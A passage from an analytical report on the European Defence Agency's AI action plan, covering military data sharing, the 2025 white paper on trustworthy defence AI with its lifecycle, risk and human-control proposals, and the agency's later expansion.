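Data sharing is the area where the action plan is most likely to have started new work. In 2020 EDA proposed a repository, or "data lake", of anonymised and less sensitive data from military vehicles and aircraft. Kikiras gave the example of a company that needs records from real helicopters to test a promising algorithm for predicting when they will need repairs. The company would normally have to ask the manufacturer or the armed forces, who can be slow to find the right data.

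With the repository, the company could go to EDA instead. The agency would act as a trusted third party and connect the company with the country that owned the records. Small companies would probably gain most, since large manufacturers already have data from their own aircraft.

Kikiras was not sure that armed forces would agree to share data: "first we have to see whether our militaries will be willing to do this". The doubt was reasonable, because enough maintenance records could show how many of a country's helicopters are fit to fly, and removing names and serial numbers may not hide that if only one country flies the type. A ministry that contributes good data would bear this risk, while the benefits would go largely to other countries and companies with access to the results. France, which was already building its own repository, had less need of a European one.

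The proposal did influence the action plan, which included a data pool project that EDA prepared in 2021. ARTINDET's call for an image database came at about the same time. Four years later, participants in the Tallinn meeting were still discussing the need for secure, high-quality datasets. EDA's account of that meeting does not mention the repository, and it is not clear that any country ever put data into one.

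Two larger schemes have since appeared. A European Defence Artificial Intelligence Data Space is planned for 2030. In EU usage, a data space is usually an arrangement in which the owners keep their data and share them under common rules, which is quite close to the go-between role that EDA had in mind in 2020. Defence ministers also backed a secure defence cloud in November 2026. It would provide storage and computing power, which would make sharing easier for countries that want to share but would not make reluctant countries more willing.

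The 2020 repository of helicopter records and the plan's data pool are clearly related, but no published document appears to connect either of them to the later data space or cloud. Anyone who trains AI on military data needs something like these schemes, so officials could easily have developed the later ones independently.

The ICDS found that AI adoption was still uneven across European NATO members in 2026. Shared data would matter most to the countries that are behind, but EDA's opt-in projects are not well suited to closing that gap. A ministry with few AI specialists has little to offer a project such as CRAI and may struggle to use its results. A country that has not yet digitised its maintenance records cannot pool them with others.

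## The 2025 white paper on trustworthiness and the revision of the plan

On 9 May 2025 EDA published "Trustworthiness for AI in Defence" (TAID), a white paper that takes up the action plan's work on trusted AI and certification. The paper is about 100 pages long and far more detailed than anything EDA has released about the plan itself. It also mentions a proposed second version of the plan.

### Who wrote it and what it commits governments to

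Volunteers did most of the work on the white paper. Ten of the 16 named authors work for companies, three for defence ministries (two in Italy, one in Romania), two for universities and one for EDA. Seven of the ten are from Airbus, Indra, MBDA and Thales, which sell equipment to the ministries that the paper advises. Another 16 people contributed, none from a ministry. Engineers at these companies probably know best what can be tested, but their employers would gain from some of the recommendations, such as those on test facilities and European sovereignty.

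According to the version history in the European Defence Agency's white paper, the working group submitted it to the ministries for approval on 9 December 2024. *White Paper Trustworthiness For AI in Defence* (Costa Giraldo, De Jonge and colleagues), an entry in Delft University of Technology's research catalogue, gives the same day as the date of official approval. The 27 ministries are unlikely to have received and approved the text in one day, so one of the dates is probably imprecise. The ministries presumably did approve it, since the group asked EDA in March 2025 for permission to publish.

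Approving the white paper committed member states to very little, because its recommendations are not binding. The working group calls the paper "food for thought".

### The gap beside the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or runs them. But a company that sells the same drone software to an army and a fire brigade still has to comply with the Act for the fire brigade's use.

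Purely military systems remain subject to other law, including international humanitarian law, but that law does not specify how to test a neural network. Civilian technical standards are of limited help. The working group found that most of them are general and that most work on trustworthy AI covers only supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. The standards offer little guidance on scarce data or on systems that need a new approval after every update, both common military problems. Military secrecy also conflicts with the transparency that civilian rules usually require.

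The paper proposes voluntary methods to fill this gap. However, it is not entirely consistent about the Act. One passage notes that the Act is not mandatory for military applications, but another in the same chapter reads as if the Act's data governance requirements applied to defence organisations.

### A narrower definition of AI

The working group adopted the Act's definition of an AI system and quoted the OECD's nearly identical one. Under this definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

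A planning tool that relies purely on rules shows how this differs from EDA's 2019 definition, which turned on choosing among many options. Suppose supply officers write instructions for every case, such as "if a depot has less than three days' fuel, send a tanker from the nearest depot that has more than ten", and the software simply carries them out. If it selects among enough depots, tankers and routes, it probably counts as AI under the 2019 definition. It does not under the Act, whose recitals exclude systems that automatically execute rules defined solely by people. (The white paper places this exclusion in Recital 6, its number in an earlier draft. In the final text it is Recital 12.)

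But under Recital 12, systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge also count as AI. If the officers instead enter facts about roads, bridges and vehicles, and the program works out a plan that nobody wrote down, it may well be AI under the Act. The new definition therefore excludes only some rule-based tools. This is consistent with the white paper, whose engineering methods cover rule-based ("symbolic") AI as well as machine learning.

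The working group thinks the definition needs expanding to cover military doctrine, values and the presence of an enemy, though it proposes no wording. These do not seem to belong in a definition. An enemy's attempts to fool a program affect how well it must work, but not whether it is AI.

### Additions to the taxonomy

The group found that EDA's existing taxonomy had little on trustworthiness and suggested adding technical, operational and military aspects. The main military aspect was "criticality", meaning how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Scales for this already exist for cars and aircraft, but they deal with safety, and armed forces also need to consider the mission. For example, a drone that returns to base whenever it cannot reliably interpret its camera images may be safe but unable to complete its mission.

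The paper also lists who has a stake in a military AI system. It starts from the six groups in an international standard: providers, producers, customers, partners, subjects and authorities. For defence, it distinguishes authorised operators from unauthorised ones, such as hackers, and divides subjects into allied, neutral and opposing. It adds that the supplier of a military system usually has to transfer the risk formally to the user, because only the state may use force.

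The white paper's list of subjects does not match its own definition. It defines a "subject" as anyone the system affects, but describes opponents as people who design hostile AI and neutrals as people who develop AI for general purposes. A civilian living next to a target fits the definition but none of the paper's three types.

### From risk assessment to a tested system

The engineering proposals begin with procurement. A ministry would assess the risks of an AI system before the critical design review, the point at which a design is settled enough to build. Engineers would then design a remedy for each risk and choose how to measure whether it works.

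For software that finds anti-aircraft missile batteries in aerial images, for example, one risk is that it misses camouflaged ones. One remedy might be an infrared camera, and the measure could be the share of camouflaged batteries that the software finds in trials. Those it still misses are the "residual risk", which the armed forces must either accept or send back to the engineers.

The European Defence Agency's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025) provides a starting list of risks. The main paper names 45 properties to measure, and the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness Properties Annex* (2025) covers them in more detail. The properties overlap a good deal. "Quality", for example, includes accuracy, timeliness and interpretability, which are also separate properties. A ministry would have to select a few, because filling in the forms for all 45 could take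 more time than the trials.

For development, the group borrowed a W-shaped lifecycle from civil aviation, including work by the EU's aviation safety agency, which Kikiras had planned to study for this purpose. Engineers often draw a conventional project as a V: down one side from requirements to detailed design, then up the other through matching tests. The W adds a second round because a model is developed on one computer and used on another:

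1. Engineers write requirements for the AI component and describe the conditions in which it must work, known as its operational design domain.
2. They collect and prepare data or, for symbolic AI, facts and rules.
3. They train the model or write its logic.
4. They test it on the development computers, including on cases it has not seen before.
5. They adapt it to the hardware of the actual vehicle or weapon.
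6. They test it again there, first in parts and then as a whole.

The second round matters because a large neural network may need to be shrunk to fit a drone's processor, which can change its output. In one of the paper's fictional examples, a system gives different results after installation, and engineers lose a lot of time tracing the discrepancies. The group also wants the model tested together with the software that prepares its input and handles its output, since neither is much use without the other.

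### When the enemy changes the conditions

The lifecycle works best if the operating conditions stay roughly as described. In civilian use they often do, but a military opponent has good reason to change them. In the paper's example, the enemy covers its missile batteries with vegetation overnight, and an aircraft's AI, which has learned to treat vegetation as background, no longer detects them. The armed forces then have to retrain the model before the next day's mission.

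They may not have time to go through the whole W again. The working group accepts this and writes that engineers and certification authorities need to invent new approaches that balance safety against the aims of the mission. It does not propose any, which leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved.

Differences between civilian and military operating conditions also limit what armed forces can reuse from civilian industry. A collision-avoidance system certified for civil aviation can go into a military aircraft that will fly in the same conditions. An obstacle detector from a civilian car may be impossible to reuse, because nobody has the data to redefine its operating conditions for military terrain.

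The group therefore expects a shift from development assurance, which relies on evidence gathered before a system enters service, towards runtime assurance, which checks the system while it operates. A monitor might detect that camera images no longer resemble the training data and switch to a simpler program or alert a person. Runtime assurance makes sense where tests cannot cover every condition, but the monitor can also fail, so it needs testing too.

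The working group warns against treating people as the last safeguard for failing technology. In another of the fictional examples, a pilot gets out of practice because AI handles the approach to landing, and then has to take over when wind shear switches the AI off. The group wants designers to study boredom, fatigue and lost communications in advance.

### Decisions across several domains

The paper includes nine use cases. The one worked through in the main text is a command system that draws on sensors on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. In this example, several threats arrive at different speeds, and AI combines the data, picks out what matters, ranks the threats and helps assign a weapon to each.

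To analyse such a system, the group first chooses the characteristics that matter and describes the system and its users. It marks each effect as an opportunity, a risk or neutral, and then decides whether the balance is acceptable. These are the main effects it identified:

| Affected | Expected gains | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Faster responses, better recognition, new functions | Costly design and updates, failure during a mission |
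| The mission | Quicker reactions, better coordination with allies | A security breach that compromises the mission |
| The operator | Less work sorting sensor data | Loss of control, unclear system status, decisions that are hard to understand |

The analysis is a useful checklist, but its marks do not show the size of an effect. It lists eleven different opportunities and eight different risks, but comparing these totals means very little because assigning the wrong weapon could outweigh all eleven gains. The "neutral" mark is also misleading. The method reserves it for cases with no perceptible gain, yet the group applies it to the assessment of each side's intentions, where AI could help a lot and a breach could do serious damage.

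The European Defence Agency's annex on use cases places the scenario at the tactical level, where events unfold quickly and the operator's problems are therefore harder to solve. An explanation of why the system chose a particular interceptor is of little use if the operator can't read it before the missile arrives.

### Human control and values

The group's 18 human factors requirements cover training, staffing and the design of controls. One is that an operator must always be able to see whether the person or the machine is in control. The requirements apply to the whole organisation, because a well-designed screen does not help much if the crew is exhausted or nobody has decided who is responsible for mistakes.

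The European Defence Agency's white paper is more permissive on human control than the "human-in-the-loop rule" in the agency's magazine. The working group treats a person in the loop as the norm but accepts that autonomous systems may be preferable or necessary when time is short or human intervention would be riskier, if they have strict ethical guidelines and fail-safes. It calls meaningful human control one of the most contentious subjects in the field and expects the agency to consider more research. The agency's *Human Factors Case Study Annex* (2025) uses a drone capable of autonomous attack as its example.

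The group recommends value-based engineering to address ethics. Designers describe what a system will do, imagine it in use worldwide and ask whom it would help or harm. They turn the values at stake into requirements, and each requirement into a software function or an organisational rule. For an air defence system, concern for civilians might lead to a display of where debris would fall, or a rule that a second officer must approve shots over a city. A certified "Value Lead" with demonstrated personal integrity, which seems hard to certify, would oversee the work.

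The group prefers this method to the lists of principles in about 80 existing documents on AI ethics. It argues that these lists are too abstract for engineers and omit military concerns such as proportionality. Yet its second ethical recommendation is to follow the EU's list of seven requirements. The method and the list are compatible if the list serves as a minimum, but some of the list's civilian wording suits defence poorly. For example, one recommendation is that people of any age or ability should be able to use AI products, which makes more sense for a public website than for a missile launcher.

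### The fourteen recommendations

The paper closes with 14 recommendations to member states and EU defence organisations, which fall into five groups:

- On risk, they call for a European repository of AI risks in defence and a framework for managing them.
- On testing, they ask for test facilities, a standard way to evaluate general-purpose AI, a managed move towards runtime assurance, and a process for approving gradual changes.
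- On common references, they propose an updated AI taxonomy, a plan for defence standards and more use cases.
- On technology and supply, they cover scarce data, AI in embedded hardware and the effects of AI on European sovereignty.
- On people, they want teams from several disciplines and more attention to human factors and ethics.

The repository could be one of the cheaper and more useful items. If one country discovers that fresh snow causes errors in its vehicle detector, the others could test theirs before winter. But a list of weaknesses in European military AI would be valuable to an enemy, so governments may withhold the most important entries, as they might with shared data.

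None of the 14 has a publicly confirmed result that EDA attributes to the white paper. Some later work covers related subjects, such as the planned study of generative AI, but a study is not a standard evaluation. EDA's report for 2025 also mentions an update of OSRA, but no new material on trustworthy AI in it.

Testing has seen the most activity. In 2025 EDA ran a campaign on autonomous logistics at two Italian army sites near Rome, with 108 experts from 22 countries. It produced a guide that ministries can use when buying such systems. The campaign ended in July, only two months after the white paper came out, so EDA must have planned most of it beforehand. In October 2026 EDA called for closer cooperation on testing, which is consistent with the recommendations but could easily have happened without them.

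### Version 2.0 and the stronger agency

The working group expected its recommendations to "feed partially" into a proposed version 2.0 of the action plan, which would cover the same topics in more detail and add others. As of December 2026, no such version, draft or timetable appears to be public. EDA's report for 2025 refers to the "Action Plan on Artificial Intelligence" without a version number, so this is probably the original plan. EDA may be working on a revision internally, or the idea may have lapsed.

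*EDA and EU Military Committee deepen cooperation as Agency's role expands* (European Defence Agency, 2026) links the agency's larger role to a mandate from October 2025. The agency reported in December 2025 that ministers had discussed five lines of action for strengthening it (European Defence Agency, 2025). In May 2026 they agreed to strengthen it in steps over three years and endorsed the first step (European Defence Agency, 2026). The five lines include more research and innovation and a dedicated structure for joint procurement.

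The Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Defence)* (2026) lists a Steering Board meeting on 28 September, chaired by the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas. The European Defence Agency (EDA) announced the same day that member states had approved its strengthening. Agence Europe's *European Defence Agency aims to have complete picture of its strengthening* reported that EDA's chief executive, André Denk, planned to bring the phases for 2027 and 2028 to that meeting, so the approval probably covered them.

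Denk said the agency had 235 staff in December 2025 and that he expected 50 more by the end of 2026. In November the ministers set the 2027 budget at €78 million, up 8.7% on 2026, according to Nordic Defence Sector. That is more than twice the 2021 budget, without adjusting for inflation.

No published decision appears to connect this growth with version 2.0. More research staff would make a revision easier and could help EDA produce the strategic research agenda on AI that it announced in 2020. But the new procurement structure will also need staff, and the ministers' priorities may take up staff time. AI is not itself one of the eight fields for cooperation that ministers backed in November 2026, but several of them, such as unmanned ground vehicles and defence against drones, will probably depend on it. The countries involved may have to write their own requirements for trustworthy AI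 before EDA finishes a new plan.
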